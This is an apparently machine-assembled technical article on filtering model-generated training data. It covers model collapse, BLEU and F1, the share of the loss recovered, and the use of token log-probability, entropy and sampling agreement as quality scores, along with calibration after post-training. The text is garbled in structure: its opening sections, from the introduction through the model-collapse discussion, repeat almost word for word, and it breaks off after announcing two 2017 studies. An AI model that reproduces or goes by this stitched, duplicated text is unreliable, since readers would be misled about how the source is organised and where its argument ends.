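# Filtering Synthetic Training Data by Model Confidence or a Learned Quality Model

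## What is lost when a model trains on generated text, and how recovery is measured

A growing share of the text used to train language models comes from other language models. Developers use it because it is cheap and the supply of good human writing is finite, but a model trained on it often does worse than one trained on human text. One remedy is filtering, which scores each generated example and removes the low-scoring ones before training. The score can come from the probabilities that the generating model assigned to its own words, or from a separate model trained to predict quality. How much a filter helps depends on what was lost by training on generated text and on how recovery is measured.

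Real data consists of training examples that people wrote, such as the German sentence "Die Sitzung ist geschlossen" from a parliamentary record, paired with a human translator's "The sitting is closed." If a translation model instead translates the German sentence as "The meeting is closed", the new pair is generated data (much of the literature says "synthetic"), even though a person wrote the German half. The model that produced the English is the generator, and the model that later trains on the pair is the student.

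A question-answering example consists of a passage, a question and an answer. The example is real if a person reads an encyclopedia passage about the Eiffel Tower, writes the question "Whose company built the tower?" and marks the words "Gustave Eiffel" in the passage as the answer. It counts as generated if a model supplies the answer, or both the question and the answer. Real data can still contain errors, because translators make mistakes and annotators mark the wrong words. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024), who tested filters on both translation and question answering in *Regurgitative Training*, state that they do not assume human data is error-free. They are interested in which kind of data produces the better student.

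### Where the generated text comes from

Researchers study quite different situations under the name of synthetic data, and results from one often do not carry over to another.

The most favorable case is a generator that is stronger than the student. This is usually called distillation. A small model trains on the outputs of a large one and gains some of its ability, because those outputs contain something the student lacked. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares this with self-training on mathematics problems, using equal amounts of data. In every run, training on an outside teacher's solutions enabled the model to solve 8 to 11 problems that it had rarely or never solved before, compared with 0 to 2 when it trained on its own solutions.

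However, a capable generator does not guarantee good training data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on web text, on the output of a 7-billion-parameter generator, and on mixtures of the two. Training only on web pages rephrased by the generator was no better than training on the original pages, and training only on textbook-style text that the generator composed from keywords was clearly worse. But models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least at the larger data budgets.

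Results are mixed when a model trains once on its own output, although one would expect little change or a slight decline because nothing has been added from outside. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that training on a model's own raw output can hurt performance, while training only on answers that passed a strict self-check improved it in several domains. The same paper cites another 2026 method, Simple Self-Distillation, that improved code generation with raw output. The loss therefore has to be measured in each case. In this setting, the filter seems to be almost the only possible source of new information, and a filter that relies on the model's own confidence probably adds little.

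Small losses can add up when each student model generates the training text for the next. On the open web, this loop involves many developers' models, because each developer's crawler collects text from everybody's models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, studied this version in theory and with language models. Their models picked up concepts missing from their own training data, but also grew more alike.

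### Errors and missing variety

Researchers suspect two reasons why generated text is worse to learn from. Zhang and colleagues found signs of both in machine translations, though they call their evidence suggestive.

One cause of the loss is error in the generated text. The generator mistranslates a word or picks the wrong span of a passage, and the student learns the mistake. The other cause is a lack of variety, which is harder to see because every example can be correct. Generators favour common words and constructions, so a student trained only on "the meeting is closed" has no chance to learn "the sitting stands adjourned."

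Part of this narrowing comes from sampling alone. Suppose a word has probability $q$ at each position and the generator writes $M$ words. If we treat the positions as independent, the chance that the word never appears is $(1-q)^M$. For a word with a probability of one in 10,000 and a generated text of 10,000 words, that chance is about 37%. If the word never appears, a student that learns from this text alone has no evidence that it exists. Developers' sampling choices often make this loss worse. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that a low temperature (a setting that shifts probability toward the most likely words) removes rare events from the generated text before any student sees it.

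A quality filter only deletes examples, so it can remove a wrong translation but cannot restore a word that the generator never wrote. If a rare word does appear in the generated text, the filter may happen to raise its share by discarding other examples. A filter that keeps the generator's most confident outputs is more likely to lower that share, because correct but unusual phrases can have low probability, just as mistakes can. It may therefore make the data more accurate but less varied.

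### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), the *Nature* paper that made the term famous, defines it as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, the model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning the rare cases. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. Three sources of error compound over the generations: finite samples can miss rare items by chance, the model's form may be too limited to represent the data, and the training procedure may miss the best fit even where the form allows one.

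Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia text, had it continue every 64-token block with another 64 tokens, trained the next model on the result, and repeated this over several generations. Perplexity rose, meaning that the models gave real text lower probability, although the later models still learned part of the task. When each round also included a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. Without that data, the text could be very strange by about the ninth generation. For example, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

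The set-up was harsh in two ways. The generator used beam search, a decoding method that looks for the most probable continuation and so by itself removes rare text. Each generation also discarded all or most of the original data, which no developer has a reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested what happens if the old data are kept. They trained sequences of small language models on a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" data here means only the original data. Test error rose from round to round when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but it stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data.

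The models in the accumulating condition trained on more data, which could have explained the difference. So Gerstgrasser and colleagues also let the fully generated dataset grow to the same size, and error still rose, though more slowly. They proved that for linear regression, error under accumulation stays below a fixed bound no matter how many rounds follow. For image models, however, error rose slowly even with accumulation.

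Much of the disagreement since then has been about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some based on average error on real data and others on shrinking variance or the disappearance of rare cases. They note that in the original preprint's language experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, which is collapse under some of the eight definitions but not others. They predict that average error will not grow catastrophically as long as generated text accumulates alongside real text. They expect some rare data to be lost, but leave open how much and how fast.

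*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyzed a simple model that only records word frequencies and retrains on its own samples. It showed that the time until a word disappears is about proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original text. A word that occurred ten times disappears roughly ten times sooner than one that occurred a hundred times.

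In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent models as a network, with an arrow wherever one trains on another's output, and derive a necessary and sufficient condition for collapse. A model is at risk of collapse if it trains on text from another model that has no path back to a stable source, even if it also receives good data from elsewhere. A stable source can be natural data or a model that no longer updates. This covers distillation, where a student can do well on generated labels alone because the teacher stays fixed. The proofs concern linear regression and a broad family of statistical estimators, so they are only a guide for large language models.

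How much real data is needed is less settled. According to the summary of earlier work in *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), enough human data prevents collapse, but a small fixed proportion does not. Li and Zou (2026) show one reason for this in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*. If a biased generator labels a fixed share $p$ of the training examples, and real and generated examples come in random order, adding more data cannot reduce the error below a certain floor. This floor is of order $p^2$ times a measure of the mismatch between generator and truth. Training on the generated examples first and then the real ones removes the floor.

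I think the apparent conflict with the accumulation result again comes mostly from different definitions. A model's error can stay bounded and still be permanently higher than the error of a model trained only on real data.

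## What is lost when a model trains on generated text, and how recovery is measured

Developers train language models on a growing share of text generated by other language models, because it is cheap and the supply of good human writing is finite. But a model trained on generated text often does worse than one trained on human text. One remedy is filtering, which means scoring each generated example and training only on those that score well. The score can come from the probabilities that the generating model assigned to its own words, or from a separate model trained to predict quality. How much filtering helps depends on what was lost by training on generated text and on how recovery is measured.

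Real data consists of training examples that people wrote, such as the German sentence "Die Sitzung ist geschlossen" from a parliamentary record paired with a human translator's "The sitting is closed." If a translation model instead translates the German as "The meeting is closed," the new pair is generated data, which much of the literature calls "synthetic," even though a person wrote the German sentence. The model that produced the English is the generator, and the model that later trains on the pair is the student.

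In question answering, an example is real if, say, a person reads an encyclopedia passage about the Eiffel Tower, writes the question "Whose company built the tower?" and marks the words "Gustave Eiffel" in the passage as the answer. The example counts as generated if a model supplies the answer, or both the question and the answer. Real data can still contain errors, because translators make mistakes and annotators mark the wrong words. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2024), who tested filters on both tasks in *Regurgitative Training*, explicitly do not assume that human data is error-free. They care about which kind of data produces the better student model.

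### Where the generated text comes from

Researchers study quite different situations under the name of synthetic data, and results from one often do not carry over to another.

Training on generated text works best when the generator is stronger than the student, because the text then contains something the student lacks. This is usually called distillation when a small model trains on the outputs of a large one and gains some of its ability. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares training on an outside teacher's solutions with self-training on mathematics problems, using equal amounts of data. Among problems that the starting model rarely or never solved, it became able to solve 8 to 11 in every run after training on the teacher's solutions, compared with 0 to 2 after training on its own.

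However, a capable generator does not guarantee good training data. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models from scratch, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on web text, on the output of a 7-billion-parameter generator, and on mixtures of the two. Training only on web pages that the generator had rephrased was no better than training on the original pages. Training only on textbook-style text that the generator composed from keywords was clearly worse. But models trained on a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least at the larger data budgets.

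Results are mixed when a model trains once on its own output, although one would expect it to stay roughly the same or get slightly worse, since no outside information has been added. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that training on a model's own raw output can hurt, while training only on answers that passed a strict self-check brought gains in several domains. The same paper cites another 2026 method, Simple Self-Distillation, that improved code generation with unchecked output. The loss therefore needs to be measured in each case. The filter seems to be almost the only possible source of new information here, and a filter that relies on the model's own confidence adds little.

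Small losses can add up when the student becomes the next generator, its output trains another student, and the cycle repeats. On the open web, many models are part of this cycle because each developer's crawler collects text from everybody's models. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) studies this version in theory and with language models. The models in the study picked up concepts that their own training data had missed, but they also grew more alike.

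### Errors and missing variety

Researchers suspect two reasons why generated text is worse to learn from. Zhang and colleagues found signs of both in machine translations, though they call their evidence suggestive.

One cause of loss is generator error: the generator mistranslates a word or picks the wrong span of a passage, and the student learns the mistake. The other cause is that generators favour common words and constructions, which is harder to see because every training example can be correct. For example, a student that only reads "the meeting is closed" has no chance to learn "the sitting stands adjourned."

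Part of this narrowing comes from sampling alone. Suppose a word has probability $q$ at each position and the generator writes $M$ words. If we treat the positions as independent, the chance that the word never appears is $(1-q)^M$. For a word with a probability of one in 10,000 and a generated text of 10,000 words, this is about 37%. In that case, a student trained only on this text has no evidence that the word exists. Developers' sampling settings often make the narrowing worse. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that a low temperature, which shifts probability toward the most likely words, removes rare events from the generated text before any student sees it.

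A quality filter only deletes examples, so it can remove a wrong translation but cannot restore a word that the generator never wrote. If a rare word does appear in the generated pool, the filter may happen to raise its share by discarding other examples. A filter that keeps the generator's most confident outputs is more likely to lower that share, because unusual but correct phrases can have low probability, just as mistakes can. Such a filter may make the data more accurate but less varied.

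### Model collapse

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint, and a *Nature* paper made it famous the following year. That paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), defines it as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, the model loses the tails of the distribution, meaning the rare cases. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. The paper identifies three sources of error that compound over generations. Finite samples can miss rare items by chance, the model may be too limited in form to represent the data, and the training procedure may miss the best fit even where the form allows one.

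Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue every 64-token block of that text with another 64 tokens, trained the next model on the result, and repeated this over several generations. The later models still learned part of the task, but their perplexity rose, meaning they gave real text lower probability. The damage was minor when each round also included a random 10% of the original data. In one case, a ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

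The set-up was harsh because the generator used beam search, a decoding method that looks for the most probable continuation and so removes rare text by itself. Each generation also discarded all or most of the original data, which developers have little reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested what happens when the old data are kept. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "real" data here just means the original data. Test error rose from round to round when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the output was added to the earlier data.

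The models in the accumulating condition saw more data, which could have explained the difference. So Gerstgrasser and colleagues also let the fully generated dataset grow to the same size, and performance still got worse, though more slowly. For linear regression, they proved that error under accumulation stays below a fixed bound no matter how many rounds follow. For image models, error rose slowly even with accumulation.

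Much of the disagreement since then has been over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, some about average error on real data, some about shrinking variance or the loss of rare cases. They point out that in the original preprint's language experiment, perplexity rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level, which counts as collapse under only some of the eight definitions. They forecast that average error will not grow catastrophically as long as generated text accumulates alongside real text. They expect some rare data to be lost, but leave open how much and how fast.

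*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyzes how quickly words disappear from simple models that only estimate word frequencies and repeatedly retrain on their own samples. The time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original text, so a word with ten occurrences disappears in about a tenth of the time it takes a word with a hundred.

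Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, derive a necessary and sufficient condition for collapse. They represent the models as a network, with an arrow wherever one trains on another's output. A model is at risk if it trains on text from any model that has no path back to a stable source, even if it also receives good data from elsewhere. A stable source can be natural data or a model that no longer updates. This is why a student model in distillation can do well when trained only on generated labels, since its teacher stays fixed. The proofs cover linear regression and a broad family of statistical estimators, so they are only a guide for large language models.

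How much real data must stay in the mix is less settled. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) summarizes earlier work as saying that enough human data prevents collapse, but small fixed proportions do not suffice. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, show one way this can happen. If a biased generator labels a fixed share $p$ of the training examples, and real and generated examples come in random order, adding more data cannot reduce error below a floor. The floor is of order $p^2$ times a measure of the mismatch between generator and truth. Training on the generated examples first and the real ones afterwards removes this floor.

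This result and the accumulation result probably differ only in their definitions, since an error can stay bounded forever and still be higher than that of a model trained only on real data. For filtering, the interesting part of the formula is the mismatch. Discarding any generated examples lowers $p$, but discarding the right ones should lower the mismatch too.

Rare cases are still the hardest to preserve. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) uses measurements from a single generation to estimate the probability that coverage of a rare region will drop below a set fraction within a given number of rounds. The estimate applies when every round mixes fixed quotas of fresh real data and the previous model's output.

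### BLEU, exact match and F1

To speak of a loss one needs a score. In translation the most common one is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\{1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\}\cdot \exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n \log p_n\Big)$$

Here $c$ is the length of the machine translation and $r$ is the length of the reference, so the first factor penalises translations that are too short. The term $p_n$ is the fraction of $n$-word sequences in the machine translation that also occur in the reference. The weights $w_n$ are usually equal, and $N$ is usually 4. The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

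BLEU's main weakness is that it rewards matching the reference's wording and not only its meaning. If the output is "The meeting is closed" and the reference is "The sitting is closed", three of the four words match, and so does one of the three two-word sequences, but no three- or four-word sequence does. With $N=4$, this sentence on its own would score zero. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

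Question answering has two simpler scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit. It ignores word order and takes the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of words in the model's answer that are in the reference) and recall (the fraction of words in the reference that are in the model's answer). If the reference is "Gustave Eiffel" and the model answers "engineer Gustave Eiffel", exact match is 0, precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. Papers report the average over all questions.

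### The share of the loss recovered

With a score in hand, one can train three students from the same starting model and on the same inputs (the same German sentences, say). One gets the real outputs, one gets all the generated outputs, and one gets only the generated outputs that passed the filter. Then

$$\text{share of the loss recovered} = \frac{\text{filtered} - \text{unfiltered}}{\text{real} - \text{unfiltered}}$$

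In a hypothetical example, a student trained on real data scores 36 BLEU, one trained on unfiltered generated text scores 30, and one trained on filtered generated text scores 33. Filtering recovers (33 − 30) / (36 − 30), or 50%, of the lost score.

But a filter both selects examples and reduces their number. The reduction alone can help, because a student that trains on a smaller amount of flawed text moves less far from a good starting point. A random-subset control separates the two effects by training another student on the same number of generated examples, picked at random. If that student scores 31, one of the three points gained came from using fewer examples, and selection closed (33 − 31) / (36 − 31), or 40%, of the remaining gap. If it scores 29 instead, because the student needed more examples, selection closed 4 of 7 points, or 57%, and the plain ratio understates the effect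 of selection.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) includes a control of this kind for image generators. One student trained on 40,000 images selected by an entropy-based rule, and another trained on 40,000 chosen at random. Both sets came from a pool of 32,768 original real images, 10,000 fresh real ones and 10,000 generated ones. The student trained on the selected images was much better. But most of the pool was real, so the rule could have won partly by keeping more real images. Drawing both subsets only from generated examples would be a cleaner test of a filter for generated data.

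Even with the control in place, the ratio can mislead when the gap between the real and unfiltered scores is tiny, because noise can be as large as the gap. If the real score is 36.0 and the unfiltered score is 35.8, a filtered score of 35.9 means 50% recovered, but noise of ±0.2 in the filtered score could put the result anywhere from −50% to 150%. Zhang and colleagues had a similarly small gap in one comparison, and random fluctuation partly hid the pattern.

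The formula also fails when the real data are a poor baseline. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, describes a corpus that models generated from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this corpus was compared with two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs. It beat them by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones, even after those two had extra training in the answer format. With these results, the formula's denominator is negative, so it would give a negative share to a filter that improved the generated corpus further. Wikipedia's text isn't bad, but it contains few questions and little worked reasoning, and the generated corpus has plenty of both.

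Unequal amounts of data are a less obvious problem in these comparisons. *Phantom Gains* notes that, under their original protocols, the self-training method in its comparison kept 50 examples per round and the distillation method kept 247, a 4.9-fold difference unrelated to quality. Someone who can generate text almost for free may reasonably ask whether ten times as much of it beats a small real dataset, but that question is about cost, which the share of the loss recovered doesn't measure.

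The recovery ratio should be reported with the starting model's own score and some measure of variety or of performance on rare cases. If the model in the invented example had scored 34 before this training, the student with "50% recovered" would be worse than when it started. The measure of variety or rare cases is needed because BLEU and F1 are averages, so a filter can recover half the lost score by removing errors without bringing back the rare words.

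## Scoring examples by the generator's own confidence

Each time a generator writes a word, it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A developer who saves these probabilities can turn them into a confidence score for each generated example with almost no extra computation, and without a second model or human ratings.

The idea comes from self-training, a method for classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trace to a 1965 paper by Scudder. Suppose a developer has 1,000 emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and 100,000 unlabelled ones. She trains a classifier on the labelled emails, runs it on the others, and picks out those whose predicted label has the highest probability, say above 0.99. She adds these to the training set with the classifier's labels and trains again. This only helps if more confident labels are more likely to be correct. If wrong labels get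 probabilities as high as right ones, the classifier trains on its own mistakes.

A classifier gives one probability per label, so its confidence is easy to read off. A translation model gives a probability for each word, and none of these is the probability that the whole translation is right. The developer has to combine them into a single score, which may not track correctness.

### From token probabilities to a score

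Language models generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a source sentence $x$ and a translation $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the model gives each token a probability $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, which depends on the source and the tokens already generated. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole translation, but the product shrinks with every token, even in a good translation. A 20-token translation with a probability of 0.9 per token gets $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, while a 5-token translation with 0.7 per token gets $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$.

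Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, therefore averaged the logarithms:

$$\text{log-probability per token} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Values closer to zero mean more confidence. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the negative of this average, so it ranks examples by confidence in the same order, but lower perplexity means more confidence.

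Both scores use only the probability of the token that the generator wrote. Entropy uses the whole distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at each position, and the score for the sentence is again an average:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v), \qquad \text{entropy} = \frac{H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_T}{T}$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$, and $H_t$ is the entropy at that position. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when it is spread across many tokens.

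For example, take a vocabulary of three words and an output of two. The probabilities are (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) at the first position and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) at the second:

$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 2(0.05\ln 0.05) \approx 0.39, \qquad -0.4\ln 0.4 - 2(0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 1.09$$

The mean entropy is 0.74 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). The entropy at the second position is close to the maximum for three words, $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. If the generator wrote the most likely word both times, the log-probability per token is $(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.4)/2 \approx -0.51$ and the perplexity is 1.67. If it instead wrote one of the words with probability 0.3 at the second position, the log-probability per token is −0.65 and the perplexity is 1.92. The mean entropy is still 0.74 because entropy doesn't depend on which word the generator wrote.

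### Answers marked in a passage

Many question-answering models do not write an answer. They mark one in the passage, by giving every token a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being its end. Zhang and colleagues multiply the two for each candidate span $a$, divide by the sum over all candidates $A$, and take the entropy of the result:

$$p(a) = \frac{p^{\text{start}}(a)\,p^{\text{end}}(a)}{\sum_{a' \in A} p^{\text{start}}(a')\,p^{\text{end}}(a')}, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_{a \in A} p(a)\log p(a)$$

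Suppose a model reads the passage about the Eiffel Tower and gives "Gustave" a start probability of 0.7 and an end probability of 0.1, and "Eiffel" 0.3 and 0.9. The span "Gustave Eiffel" gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, "Eiffel" alone gets 0.27 and "Gustave" alone gets 0.07. Dividing each by their sum of 0.97 gives 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07, and the entropy is about 0.83 nats. Much of that entropy comes from splitting probability between "Gustave Eiffel" and "Eiffel", although most people would accept either answer.

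### Agreement among repeated samples

When a commercial generator does not provide its probabilities, a developer can request several outputs for the same input and measure how much they agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. The confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, so if 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

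Long outputs rarely fall into clear groups, so Fomicheva and colleagues used the average similarity between pairs of translations. They produced 30 translations of each sentence with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run. One Estonian sentence was about people fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika. The system's normal translation was "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri", and the dropout runs mentioned a penny, a silver bullet and a coffin. For a correctly translated sentence, the runs differed only in details such as "gap" for "split". Dropout requires access to the network, so a developer with a closed generator has to use random sampling instead. Either way, scoring takes much more compute because each example needs many generations.

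### How well confidence tracks quality

Confidence only has to rank better examples above worse ones for a filter that keeps the top half, but keeping everything above 0.8 also requires the confidence values to be accurate. A model is calibrated if about 80% of its answers with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at other levels. A model can rank examples well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if all its confidence values are too high by a similar amount.

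Fomicheva and colleagues asked professional translators to rate machine translations of Wikipedia sentences from 0 to 100. They computed the Pearson correlation between each score and the ratings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. The signs for entropy are reversed here, so higher is better in every column.

| Translation direction | Mean rating | Log-probability per token | Entropy | Agreement with dropout |
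|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 84.8 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| English–Chinese | 67.0 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Romanian–English | 68.8 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Estonian–English | 64.4 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Sinhala–English | 51.4 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Nepali–English | 37.7 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Confidence is clearly informative about translation quality in most language directions, but only weakly so for English–German, where nearly all the translations were good and differed only subtly. A confidence filter should therefore work best on a mediocre generator whose outputs vary widely in quality.

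Results are similar for translation systems built on large language models. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, compared log-probability with expert ratings for English–German. The rank correlation was about 0.52 to 0.54, depending on the amount of selected data used for fine-tuning, and barely changed between 7 and 13 billion parameters. It rose a lot when they trained the model to give higher probability to translations that a separate quality model scored highly. The resulting log-probability predicted the ratings better than CometKiwi, a widely used quality model. But confidence is no longer an independent signal after this training, because it reflects the quality model's scores.

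Confidence is much less useful for finding which words are wrong. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) measured average precision, which is higher when a score ranks wrong words above correct ones. On translations by Aya 23, a multilingual language model, entropy reached 0.10, compared with 0.05 for random guessing and 0.16 for the best of the trained models. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B on five languages. Token probability and entropy found wrong tokens with an F1 of 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.04 to 0.06 for random labels. Asking the models in words how sure they were worked about equally well. A filter for whole sentences doesn't have to locate the error, but confidence seems to be a poor tool for trimming bad phrases out of otherwise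 good translations.

The evidence is better for short factual answers. Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models, which are trained only to predict the next token, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones.

They explain this through the training objective. If a model's answers with 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of those answers would reduce its prediction error, and training tends to find such easy improvements. This explanation requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. When the model reasons at length first, the explanation no longer holds, and calibration also failed in the mathematics tests. On school-level problems, the base models'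 most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it, so a filter with a high threshold would discard many correct solutions.

### The effect of post-training

Most generators in practical use are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions, produce answers people prefer, or solve problems with checkable solutions. This post-training usually makes answers better and calibration worse, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). One reason the paper gives is that most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so training for a high score rewards confident guessing.

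A model's calibration depends partly on the kind of post-training it receives. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version with additional preference training, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, was not. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), ordinary reinforcement learning on reasoning problems substantially worsened calibration on unfamiliar tasks, but adding a reward for accurate confidence improved it.

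Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured ranking and calibration separately. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and divided the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", instead of using the probability of the answer itself. On a set of trivia questions, Qwen3-4B, a small model already trained with reinforcement learning, answered 54% correctly. It ranked its answers well: given one right and one wrong answer, it was more confident in the right one 83% of the time.

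But almost all of its confidence values were near 0 or near 1. About 25% of answers fell below a threshold of 0.1, and raising the threshold to 0.9 only increased this to 31%, so changing the threshold gives the developer little control over how much the filter removes. The filter would also let through many errors. At a threshold of 0.9 it would keep 69% of the answers, but only 54% of all answers were correct, so at least a fifth of those it kept would be wrong.

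Fine-tuning on correct examples fixed much of this. Averaged over seven tasks, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.163 to 0.034, and ranking improved from 81% to 88%. The training data included the yes/no question, which probably accounts for part of the gain. Xie and colleagues conclude that further reinforcement learning and preference training made confidence less reliable, but their averages support a milder conclusion. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrank slightly in both cases, which they attribute to higher accuracy, and ranking stayed at 81% and 79%.

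Self-checks of this kind have another bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer, and identifies this as a basic source of miscalibration. A developer may get a less biased score by presenting the generated answer as someone else's.

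### Where confidence misleads

Confident errors are the most harmful cases for a filter. Fomicheva and colleagues show two translations from Estonian with nearly the same average log-probability per token, −0.50 and −0.48. Human raters gave the first 62 points and the second 1 point. In the bad translation, very high probabilities for common function words raised the average despite low probabilities for the words that carried the meaning. The spread of the token probabilities revealed this problem, and across the six translation directions it predicted the ratings about as well as the average log-probability did.

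Unfamiliar text is another source of confident errors. The same Estonian system had an average log-probability of −0.440 on text like its training data and −0.445 on the Wikipedia sentences least like that data. Averaging over runs with dropout widened the gap, giving −0.592 on the familiar text and −0.685 on the unfamiliar text. Without a correction like this, a developer who uses the generator on a new subject gets almost no warning from its confidence scores.

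Even the examples a generator ranks highest can be poor. Wu and colleagues describe a "beam search curse", long known to translation researchers, in which a more thorough search for the most probable translation can find worse ones. Above a certain level, higher probability is only a weak sign of quality.

Dividing an output's log-probability by its length removes the automatic penalty on long outputs, but common phrasing still scores higher, so filtering can make the data less varied. This is one reason some selection methods remove the text with the highest confidence scores.

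A correct output can also get a low probability because the model spreads probability across several correct wordings. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) gives an example from Whisper, a speech model, translating Vietnamese audio into English. Whisper wrote "raccoons" where the speaker had said giraffes, and the probabilities were rightly low. They were also low at another point, but only because a comma, "like" and "such as" were all reasonable continuations. Neither log-probability nor entropy reliably distinguishes the two cases.

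Their remedy sorts the probabilities at each position, finds the last large drop, and treats the tokens above it as a group of plausible options. If the generator wrote a token from this group, that token's score is the group's total probability, so any one of three good options at 0.3 each would score 0.9. Over 14 combinations of task, model and test set, the average correlation with quality was 0.29, compared with 0.22 for entropy and 0.09 for plain probability. The comparison with plain probability is unfair, because they multiply the probabilities of all tokens without correcting for length. The results for question answering are also hard to interpret, because another model's score was used in place of correctness. The gain over entropy is more consistent for text translation, where the new score was better in all four tests, though an automatic metric judged quality there too. The method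 cannot help when the group of plausible tokens contains a confident mistake.

### Two early tests on training data

These correlations all concern the quality of an output, but a filter needs to predict how useful the output is for training, which is slightly different. Two papers from 2017 tested this directly.

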